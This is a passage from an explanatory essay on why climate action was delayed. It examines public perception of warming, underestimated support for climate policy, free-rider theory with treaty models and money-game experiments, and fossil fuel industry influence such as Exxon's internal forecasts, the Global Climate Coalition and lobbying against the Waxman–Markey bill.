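This loss of surprise would be good news if people had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still bothered people after it had stopped surprising them.

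Such a short memory hides most of the warming. At the rate Forster and colleagues estimate, people warm the world by only about 0.14 °C in five years, far less than local weather normally varies. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to simulations of the United States under very high emissions, they found that about a quarter of the years in this century would still seem cooler than normal.

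These results concern average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people may remember a flood or a wildfire for much longer. British opinion also did not follow the pattern. The share of people in Britain who said they were already feeling the effects of climate change rose from 41% in 2010 to 73% in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024). People may have learned about the change from news coverage and campaigning rather than from their own memories of the weather.

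Presentation also makes a difference. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes an experiment inspired by Princeton, New Jersey, where floods and wildfires are not a regular problem, but the local lake had failed to freeze over for several winters in a row and long-term residents missed the skating. Some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both charts.

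Compared with people who saw the temperature chart, those who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that its temperature had changed more. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations across experiments with 799 people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of those who saw the lake chart gave a higher rating than the average person who saw the temperature chart. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest that this happened because the yes-or-no record gave viewers the illusion of a sudden shift, even though the trend was gradual.

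The effect on ratings was moderate and was measured just after people looked at a chart, so it does not prove that better charts would have changed policy. The researchers leave the effect on action to future work. Still, scientists have mostly presented global warming as a slowly rising line, which seems to be one of the less alarming ways to draw it.

Public attention can also move elsewhere. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* reports that climate change featured in 0.25% of the links Americans shared on Facebook in the months before late March 2020, and in 0.05% over the following months of the pandemic. In Britain, the share of people concerned about global warming fell from 82% in 2005–06 to 60% in the early 2010s, after the financial crisis. Concern later recovered. The Climate Change Act, which Parliament had passed in 2008, stayed in force while concern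 was low. A government that acts while people are paying attention can therefore keep a policy in place after their attention moves on.

### Do people know how many others agree?

Many people who would support action think they are in a minority. For the Global Climate Change Survey, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 2021 and 2022, in 125 countries that contain 92% of the world's population and produce 96% of its greenhouse gas emissions. They asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do the same.

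Worldwide, 69% said they would pay, but people guessed on average that only 43% would. Their guesses were too low in every country. Andre and his colleagues told Evans (2024, *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*) that a majority was willing to pay in 114 of the 125 countries, while in 110 of them most people believed that fewer than half of their compatriots were. Even more people, 89%, wanted their government to do more.

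The underestimate could slow the response because most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute too. If they expect too little of others, they hold back, which seems to confirm everyone else's low expectations. Our World in Data cites a study of the United States and China in which the elites who make decisions and shape opinion also underestimated public support.

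Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1% of your income is easy, and the question did not specify a tax or say who would collect the money. Andre and his colleagues accept that saying yes does not mean supporting a particular policy, although in an American sample people who wanted more political action were more likely to favour a carbon tax. Willingness was also lowest where people could best afford to pay, with 83% saying yes in Bangladesh, compared with 48% in Britain and the United States.

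The 26-point gap may overstate how much people underestimate their compatriots' willingness to pay. Some may have guessed how many would actually pay, rather than how many would say so, and 43% could be closer to that share than 69%. People who have no idea also tend to guess near the middle, which would lower the average estimate of any large majority, but not below 50%.

A 2022 American study avoids part of this problem because its questions were about support for policies instead of personal payments. Between 66 and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but people estimated that only 37 to 43% did. The misperception therefore looks real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

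These surveys date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show that the same misperception existed in the 1990s or establish what voters want in 2026. Andre and his colleagues guessed in February 2024 that support had grown since their fieldwork, but they had no new data of their own.

### Did slow recognition cause the delay?

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that fossil CO2 emissions grew by 70% in the 34 years after 1990, even though governments had accepted that there was a problem. They had approved the IPCC's first report and soon began negotiating a treaty, although Malay Mail (2022) describes the IPCC's first experts as appealing to an "indifferent world".

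Comparisons between countries also suggest that concern is not enough, because people's willingness to pay for climate action is a poor guide to what happens to their country's emissions. The United States and Britain have cut their emissions despite being among the less willing countries, while emissions have risen in many poorer countries where willingness is high. The comparison is rough, because poorer countries started with low emissions and still need more energy.

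A fair reply is that officials can recognise a problem long before neglecting it hurts them politically. A minister who postpones a carbon tax avoids complaints about fuel prices. If voters think that emissions cuts can wait, have stopped noticing the heat and believe that few others care, the minister loses almost no support by postponing it. On this view, weak public recognition helps to explain why governments signed treaties and then did so little to carry them out. It would also have helped fossil fuel companies to defeat policies that their customers barely knew about.

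Slow recognition is a plausible explanation for the delay in the 1990s, but it becomes less convincing as concern grows. By the early 2020s, large majorities in nearly every country wanted more action, yet governments still submitted weak pledges. Politicians may not have known how strong public support was, but they also had reason to doubt that people who favoured action in general would accept a particular tax or ban.

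Slow recognition was probably the main cause of delay from Charney's report in 1979 until 1990, or until the Madrid meeting in 1995 on a more generous estimate. That is 11 to 16 of the 47 years since the report, or roughly a quarter to a third. In later years, slow recognition contributed to the delay by making inaction politically easy.

More alarm about climate change would probably achieve less now than in 1980. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them videos about the effects of climate change, particular policies, or both. The video about climate effects alone increased support for policies the least. People cared more about whether a policy would work, whether they would lose money and whether it would hurt the poor. Someone who opposes a fuel tax for those reasons may fully accept that the climate is warming but want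 others to pay for stopping it.

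## Was it a problem of countries leaving the cost to others?

A government can accept the science and still have a reason to do little, because it pays the whole cost of its own emission cuts while the benefit spreads over the world. A country free rides when it benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. Many economists think free riding is why climate treaties have achieved so little. The theory is strong and laboratory experiments support it, but what governments have done fits it less well.

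### Ten countries and a tonne of CO2

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries. Each can avoid a tonne of CO2 for $50, and each tonne avoided prevents $100 of damage, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone pays $50 and gets $10 of the benefit, so it loses $40. If all ten act, each pays $50 and gets $100 of benefit, so each gains $50.

But every country does better still if it lets the others act. If m other countries each avoid a tonne, a country ends up with:

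- 10 × (m + 1) − 50 dollars if it acts too
- 10 × m dollars if it doesn't

A country is $40 better off doing nothing, whatever m is. With nine others acting, for example, a country that stays out gains $90 instead of $50. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody acts and each country misses out on $50. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Real countries are unequal, which makes the problem somewhat easier. A country that suffered half the world's damage would get $50 back from its own tonne and break even. China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce well over half the world's fossil CO2, so a deal among a few governments could achieve a lot. But each bears only part of the damage its emissions cause.

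### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

A government can tax everyone in its country and punish those who refuse to pay, but nobody can do that to governments. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to examine what a treaty can achieve if countries stay in it only while it suits them. In both models, the treaty achieved very little when many countries shared the resource.

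The example of the ten countries shows part of the reason. Suppose six of them sign a treaty to cut emissions by a tonne each. Each member pays $50 and gets $60 in benefits, a gain of $10. If one left, the other five would each get back only the $50 they pay, so they would have no reason to continue. The treaty would collapse and the country that left would lose its $10 gain, so all six stay. A seventh country has no such reason to join, because the six will carry on without it. Joining would cost it $50 and bring it only $10 more in benefits, so it is $40 better off staying out.

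If climate damage is worse, and each tonne avoided saves $250, three countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since each gets $75 in benefits for the $50 it spends. Those three will stay in, and the other seven will leave the emissions cuts to them. In this simple model, the treaty shrinks as the world's potential gain from cooperation grows.

Members could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone leaves. But if a tenth country left and the other nine carried out that threat, each of the nine would give up a gain of $40, so the tenth has good reason to think they are bluffing.

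A treaty can keep more countries in by requiring less. If it requires only cuts that cost $12, a country saves just $2 by leaving and may stay to protect its reputation. The Paris Agreement looks a lot like this kind of broad but shallow treaty, since nearly every country joined and each wrote its own pledge.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that tightening Kyoto's limits would not have helped by itself, because a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Barrett considered trade restrictions but worried that strong ones might lack credibility and legitimacy, and preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

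### Making it expensive to stay out

William Nordhaus, who had worked on the National Academy's 1983 report, was more hopeful about trade. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed that countries with a serious climate policy form a club and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model, without penalties, the only stable groups made minimal emissions cuts, but small trade penalties were enough to hold a large group together.

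In the ten-country example, staying out saves $40, so any penalty above $40 makes joining worthwhile. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider $5. If nine countries are in the club, the tenth faces a $45 penalty and joins, but if only three are in, an outsider pays $15 and is better off staying out. A club can therefore be very hard to start even if it would be stable once large. The example leaves out what tariffs cost the members, who pay more for imports and may face retaliation.

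The nearest real case is the European Union's carbon border charge. Factories in the EU need allowances for the CO2 they emit. The charge makes importers pay a similar price for the CO2 that foreign producers emitted in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers had only to report these emissions. The charge has applied since January 2026, but importers are not due to start paying for 2026, by buying certificates, until February 2027. It starts at 2.5% of the full rate and rises to 100% by 2034, as the EU withdraws the free allowances it gives its own factories.

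This is a much weaker penalty than the one Nordhaus had in mind, because a country with no climate policy pays nothing on the clothes or software it sells to Europe. But importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so a foreign government that introduces a carbon price keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly for this reason. Importers have not yet had to pay, so it is too early to know how many other countries will follow.

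### Games with real money

Researchers can use experiments with real money to test how people respond to incentives similar to those in climate negotiations. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran such an experiment for *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

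A fair share was €20 per player. When the risk of loss was 90%, paying was worth it, because each player kept €20 for certain if everyone paid their share, but only €4 on average if no one paid. Half of the groups still missed the target. When the risk was 10%, players who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, so it made sense not to pay, and every group missed the target.

The players in that game could see one another's payments but couldn't talk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in groups of ten and let them communicate. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, representing cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged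 an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups bought enough. Knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed, and 16 of them bought too few chips to have any chance of reaching the threshold.

The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The last player can buy the missing 15 for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. The group fails without those chips, so the player cannot leave the cost to others. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary return. The chip costs the buyer €1 but is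 worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players again face a prisoners' dilemma.

Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, about 167 chips compared with 150. They pledged nearly 16 chips each but then bought about 8. Barrett and Dannenberg likened this to the climate talks, where governments agree on a goal, pledge less than it requires and may then do less than they pledged.

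Better science could help if it located the threshold precisely enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range where the threshold could fall. Every group still failed when the range was 140 to 160 chips, but four in ten succeeded when it was 145 to 155.

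Hurlstone and his colleagues also ran their own game with 240 people, similar to Milinski's but with pledges. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold, and halfway through the game an unexpected warning narrowed the range.

| Game | Players per group | What players knew | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 6 | Target €120, 90% risk of loss | 5 of 10 |
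| | | Target €120, 50% risk | 1 of 10 |
| | | Target €120, 10% risk | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 |
| | | Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 10 of 10 |
| | | Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 |
| | | Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 0 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 6 | Threshold $120 | 9 of 10 |
| | | Threshold $0–240 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Rough warning halfway, $84–156 | 4 of 10 |
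| | | Precise warning halfway, $108–132 | 7 of 10 |

In the figures for Hurlstone's game, a group counts as successful if it paid in $120, the average threshold. The improvement from three successful groups to seven after a precise warning could be chance, because there were only ten groups in each condition. Even after that warning, only two groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

Nobody can give governments a warning that precise. The limits of 1.5 and 2 °C are political choices informed by science, and each extra tonne of emissions does a little more harm, with no obvious threshold for disaster. If the games are a good guide, these are poor conditions for cooperation.

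These games leave out a lot, though. The players start with equal money, pay out of their own pockets and suffer the loss themselves within the hour. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. No player has to win an election or deal with a coal company. The price of a chip is also fixed, whereas in a real negotiation one country's payment can lower the next country's bill, as happened when some countries bought solar panels early and made them cheaper.

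### Paying now for a benefit later

Delay adds a problem that would exist even under a single world government. Most of the benefit of a cut comes decades later, and much of it goes to people who are not yet born. Suppose the $100 of avoided damage in the ten-country example arrives in fifty years. Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 in fifty years is worth about $23 today. That is less than the $50 cost, so even all ten countries acting together would seem to lose. At 1% it is worth about $61, so they would still gain by cooperating.

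A treaty that makes countries trust one another still can't make today's voters care more about 2076. Trade penalties have an advantage here because they hurt immediately.

The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a game that tested the effect of delay. Players again had €40 and ten rounds, and groups that gave more than half of their money earned a bonus of €45 per person. Most groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day, and fewer did when it came several weeks later. When the bonus instead paid for planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations, every group failed. This version changed who benefited as well as when, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from impatience and how much from indifference to strangers, both of which also hinder climate policy.

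### Did governments behave like free riders?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think it is a mistake to treat climate policy as a free-rider problem. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argued that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would match their policies to those of other governments, and would do little without an agreement that stopped others from free riding. They reviewed countries' climate policies and found neither pattern.

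Many examples support their view. Finland, Sweden and Norway introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before there was a climate treaty. The EU and Japan ratified Kyoto after the United States had rejected it. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later, after an election changed the government.

Aklin and Mildenberger attribute such cases to conflict within each country. Climate policy creates winners, such as wind turbine makers, and losers, such as coal miners and coal plant owners. Policy changes when one side gains power over the other. The American exits from Paris fit this well, since a new president explains each change of course much better than anything China or India did. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* concludes that climate diplomats may have spent thirty years worrying too much about countries cheating.

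Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of collective action predict neither of the patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. In the ten-country example, a country is $40 better off doing nothing whatever the others do, so a free rider has no reason to match their efforts. A free rider will also make some cuts without a treaty, such as one that costs $8 and brings $10 of benefit at home. The theory predicts that countries will do too little, but they may still do something.

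This is a good objection. The Nordic carbon taxes don't refute the free-rider theory unless they cost those countries more than the countries gained. But the theory's defenders then have to say what would count as evidence against it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) put the burden of proof back on them in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. That is reasonable, because an uninformative test is not evidence that free riding caused the delay.

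### Do countries do less when others do more?

Many free-rider models predict that a country will cut emissions less when others cut more, if each extra tonne avoided is worth a little less than the one before. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found the opposite in data on 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024. A country was more likely to pass climate laws after a year in which others had passed many, and the strictness of its policies tended to rise with the average elsewhere.

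Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another. When Germany subsidises solar power, for example, other governments may conclude that doing so could pay off for them too. Melnick's model also includes free riding, and which effect is stronger depends on how optimistic governments are about the economic returns.

The correlation could have other causes, such as cheaper technology or a shared response to a UN conference. Melnick allows for a steady trend in each country and does not present the correlation as proof of causation. Counting laws is also a crude measure, because a law on flood defences counts as much as one that closes coal plants.

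Melnick also looked at American elections, which change what other countries can expect from a large emitter. If countries were free riding, they should have done more after Donald Trump won in 2016 and less after Joe Biden won in 2020. There was no clear change after 2016, and after 2020 a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. That rise is suspiciously large for a response to one foreign election, and the estimate uses more than four years of data on either side, including the pandemic and the spending programmes that followed.

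*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares pledges instead of laws. For each tonne that the United States pledged to cut, other countries together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. This shows that they did not leave the pledges to the United States. The ratio is weak evidence that US pledges caused the others, because the other countries together emit several times as much as the United States and would pledge larger cuts even if they ignored it.

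Surveys suggest that voters don't think like strict bargainers either. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found little public support for cutting emissions only if other countries do the same, but considerable support for economic sanctions against polluters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger) reported experiments in ten large emitting countries. A foreign government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy, but a pledge to cut if others cut, which is how one would try to escape a prisoners' dilemma, did not.

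### The Senate votes 95 to 0

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised the president not to sign a climate treaty that set new emissions limits for rich countries without also requiring commitments from developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so Kyoto had no realistic chance there.

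The condition about developing countries seems to reflect the free-rider theory. Senators did not want Americans to pay for cuts while factories in China and India expanded. The vote was also unanimous, which is hard to explain by coal interests alone because most states mine little coal. Even John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for the resolution.

Aklin and Mildenberger's side can point to the resolution's sponsors and its condition about economic harm. An industry that opposes any limit on emissions has good reason to complain about unfairness, because demanding that China act too sounds better than objecting to lost profits. A unanimous vote can also hide disagreement. Kerry could support the resolution as advice on how to negotiate a better treaty, while others supported it to prevent any treaty.

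Later events favour the domestic explanation, though not decisively. The Paris Agreement called for a pledge from every country, including China and India, and most Republican politicians still opposed it. Defenders of the free-rider theory can reply that China's pledge was not legally binding and allowed its emissions to keep growing for years. A treaty with binding Chinese cuts would have been a better test, but none has ever come before the Senate.

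### What evidence would separate the two explanations?

The explanations are compatible, as Kennard and Schnakenberg's argument implies. A government can face strong coal interests at home and also gain from leaving the cost to others. Free riding seems to better explain why treaties require so little, while domestic conflict seems to better explain why similar countries adopt such different policies and then reverse them.

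The EU's border charge could help show how much the cost of acting alone and domestic conflict each matter. The charge affects countries that sell a lot of steel and cement to Europe more than otherwise similar countries that sell little. If the more exposed countries adopt carbon prices much faster as the charge rises towards 2034, the cost of acting alone was probably a real obstacle. If they adopt them only where parties friendly to climate policy win elections, domestic conflict matters more. The second American exit from the Paris Agreement offers another comparison, if researchers can separate its effect from that of changes of government elsewhere.

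The most useful evidence may come from policies that would leave a country better off even if others did nothing. Burning less coal makes the local air cleaner, and most of that benefit goes to the country that cuts back. Many governments also spend public money to keep petrol, gas or coal power cheap. Ending those subsidies would save their own taxpayers money whatever other countries did, so free riding doesn't explain why governments keep them. Drivers, fuel producers and the politicians who depend on them have reasons to want the subsidies, and they can usually make themselves heard.

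## How did fossil fuel interests slow the response?

Coal, oil and gas companies, power utilities, their workers and oil-exporting states all had a lot to lose from climate policy. In the United States, where researchers have the best records, companies cast doubt on science that their own experts accepted, paid for one-sided cost estimates and lobbied against climate bills. Some also fought to undo laws already passed. These efforts almost certainly delayed American policy. They explain less of the growth in emissions elsewhere, because many voters and governments wanted cheap fuel regardless of industry lobbying.

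### Why the losers fight harder

Suppose a law would cost ten coal companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each, for a net gain of $1 billion. Each company would have good reason to spend millions to stop the law, but hardly anyone would give up an evening to defend $20. The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Most members of a large group free ride on the efforts of others, but ten companies can much more easily agree to split the cost of a campaign, and they usually already have a trade association.

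Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, added that the stakes change over time. They divide owners into those whose assets cause warming, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and those whose assets warming threatens, such as beach houses and fisheries, and they count workers' skills as assets too. Each group's political power depends partly on what its assets are worth. A carbon tax that makes coal mines less valuable therefore leaves their owners with less money to fight the next tax. If the owners block the tax, they keep their influence, and warming lowers the value of coastal property.

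People fight hardest when they could lose everything and have no good alternative. An investment fund can sell its coal shares in an afternoon, but a miner may never find another job at the same wage. Colgan and colleagues call this existential politics. These stakes also help to explain why the fossil fuel side organised first. In 1990 a coal company could easily work out what a carbon tax would cost it, while the owner of a beach house had little idea that the house was at risk.

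### Miners, unions and oil states

In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people, the company that runs the coal mine and power plants employs 8,000. The plants generate a fifth of Poland's electricity, and the town's logo is an "on" button. Colgan and colleagues use the town to show that coal can be a way of life as well as an income, so its defenders may talk more about patriotism than wages.

Workers in carbon-dependent industries often have a voice in parties of the left, while their employers have one in parties of the right. Matto Mildenberger calls this double representation in *Carbon Captured* (2020), which compares Norway, Australia and the United States. A change of government may therefore only replace one set of carbon-dependent interests with another. In the United States, the main union federation opposed the Kyoto Protocol, and 44 Democrats in the House of Representatives voted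 against their own party's climate bill in 2009. Unions were not the main organisers of the opposition, though. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…* (2019) describes a study of groups that opposed climate action, which found that utilities were highly influential and the United Mine Workers were peripheral.

Oil-exporting states have an even simpler motive to slow climate policy, because every emissions cut abroad reduces demand for their oil. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions, but Saudi Arabia has reason to want no country to do so. Colgan and colleagues point to its efforts to undermine the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C. The Saudi positions in Madrid in 1995 and in Antalya in 2026 fit this motive better than free riding. Norway also exports a lot of oil but has been much friendlier to climate policy, so oil wealth alone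 does not determine what a government will do. Norway has moved much of its oil income into a fund that invests in other things, which makes it less dependent on future oil sales.

### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's scientists were warning its managers about global warming by 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16 forecasts in 12 documents, and the company's scientists had helped to model 12 of the forecasts.

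On average, ExxonMobil's scientists expected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04 °C, about the same as academic and government forecasters. Ten of their 16 forecasts (63%) matched the warming that followed, within the margins of error. If forecasts from the same graph or table are counted only once, ten of 12 (83%) did. Supran and colleagues gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than predicting no warming. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, while James Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66%.

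In public, however, the company's leaders emphasized uncertainty. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, although Exxon's scientists had been making them for two decades. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It has also pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York court cleared it of misleading investors. That ruling is a weak answer, because the case concerned how the company accounted for the future cost of climate rules, not what it told the public about the science. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either, since both disclose that they have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, but anyone can compare the forecasts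 with the speeches.

Exxon could have made a better defence by arguing that it was not keeping a secret that officials needed. Five of the 12 documents were papers in scientific journals, and governments had known Charney's estimate since 1979. Any harm from Exxon's public statements came from making voters less sure and giving politicians an excuse. Nobody has measured how large that effect was.

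### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony. Chemical makers had recently become subject to binding cuts in gases that damage the ozone layer, and the coalition's founders wanted to prevent similar cuts in carbon emissions. It grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years.

*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) found that oil and gas organisations made up only about 15% of the Global Climate Coalition's members on average, though one member, the American Petroleum Institute, was the oil industry's main trade association and represented all the big oil companies. Utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up 45%, with railways having a stake because they carried coal.

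By 1990 the coalition had settled on its arguments: the science was too uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to take part. These did not fit together very well, since it would hardly matter whether India cut its emissions if there was no good evidence of warming, but a senator who didn't believe one argument could use another.

Before the 1992 Rio summit, the coalition held a press conference with two well-known critics of climate science, who said there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". At the summit, it handed out a video arguing that more carbon dioxide would help feed the hungry. Privately, however, its technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that nobody could deny the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect or its possible impact on climate.

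The coalition spent only about $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, and Brulle told Grist, an environmental news site, that it had "achieved enormous success". The best evidence for this is that in 2001 the Bush administration privately told the coalition it had heeded the group's requests on Kyoto. But officials often flatter lobbyists, and the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind, so the coalition may have had less influence than the administration suggested.

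### Costs without benefits

From 1991, the American Petroleum Institute also repeatedly hired economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates to estimate the cost of climate policies. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces these studies through two decades of debate in Congress.

The 1997 study of Kyoto shows how they worked. The economists first estimated that without a treaty, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030. They subtracted what a treaty would allow, and then calculated how far energy prices would have to rise to make people use that much less energy. Clean energy could take over only at a very high price, because they assumed that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times if things went well. They arrived at a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030. (These are prices per ton of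 carbon. Per ton of CO2 they are a little over a quarter as high.)

Solar and wind power are now often cheaper than new coal or gas plants, so the assumption about clean energy was badly wrong. The economists also counted the costs of a treaty but not the benefits of the warming it would prevent. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta that he stood by the cost estimates but regretted not being able to tell the whole story.

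Politicians used the figures as if they came from a neutral source. Chuck Hagel quoted them when he introduced the 1997 Senate resolution, without mentioning that the oil industry had paid for them. Opponents of later climate bills quoted the same firm. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he cited a report that Bernstein and a former colleague had helped write at another firm.

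Franta thinks the studies played a key part in these defeats. Opponents clearly found them useful, but it is less clear that they changed any votes, since a senator from a coal state would have cited some other figure to justify the same vote. The industry's cost estimates were not always the highest. In 1991 the US Department of Energy estimated that cutting emissions by a fifth would take a carbon tax of $500 a ton, while the oil industry's consultants estimated $200.

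### What lobbying did to the 2009 climate bill

In the United States, lobbyists have to report what they spend. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched these reports for words such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade", and estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, the fossil fuel industry $370 million and transport companies $252 million. According to The Independent, environmental groups and renewable energy companies spent about a tenth as much as the high-emitting industries.

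Some of that money supported climate policy. Utilities that burned mostly gas lobbied for the 2009 climate bill because it would have hurt their coal-burning rivals more. Some companies joined groups on both sides. Spending alone also can't show whether lobbying worked.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) examines lobbying over the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. In 2009, spending on climate lobbying peaked at $362 million. The House passed the bill that year by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

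Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains how Meng and Rode worked out what each company had at stake. While Congress debated the bill, people could bet on whether it would become law, and the price of a bet showed what they thought its chances were. Meng and Rode compared changes in that price with changes in companies' share prices. In simplified form:

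r = a + b × m + g × Δp

Here r is the return on a company's shares, m is the return on the whole stock market and Δp is the change in the bill's estimated chance of passing. The number g is the effect on the company's value if the bill goes from no chance to certainty. For example, if the chance rises by 10 percentage points and the shares fall by 0.5% more than expected from the market's movement, passing the bill would cost the company about 5% of its value.

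Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, whether they expected to gain or lose. Meng and Rode built a model in which every company lobbies for its own benefit, to estimate how much lobbying changed the bill's chance of passing. They found that the companies that stood to lose lobbied more effectively, although the likely winners spent more. According to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works, the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying, and lobbying reduced this to 42%. Both summaries call this a 13% reduction, but it is 13 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the original chance.

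An earlier study had estimated that the bill's failure would cause $467 billion in extra climate damage worldwide. Multiplying that by 13% gives about $60 billion as the cost of the lobbying. The stakes look a lot like Olson's problem. Meng estimated in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. The benefit would have been about three times as large, but spread over everyone on Earth at roughly $70 each.

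The estimate rests on the strong assumptions that the betting price was a good measure of the bill's chances and that no other news moved both it and the share prices. The second is especially hard to make in the middle of a financial crisis. Meng and Rode also had to infer the effect on Congress from their model, because they could not observe lobbyists changing anyone's mind. They do not know why the firms that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively.

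Even on their figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. But the industry would still have had influence through members of Congress from coal states, campaign donations from oil companies and voters who had heard twenty years of industry advertising. The 13 points cover only the effect of lobbying on one bill, so the industry's whole influence was probably larger.

### Laws that did not last

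Opponents of a clean energy law can keep fighting it after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes followed such laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, and found that companies often misjudge a new law at first. Once they see what it costs them, they try to weaken it when regulators put it into practice, or to get legislators to repeal it.

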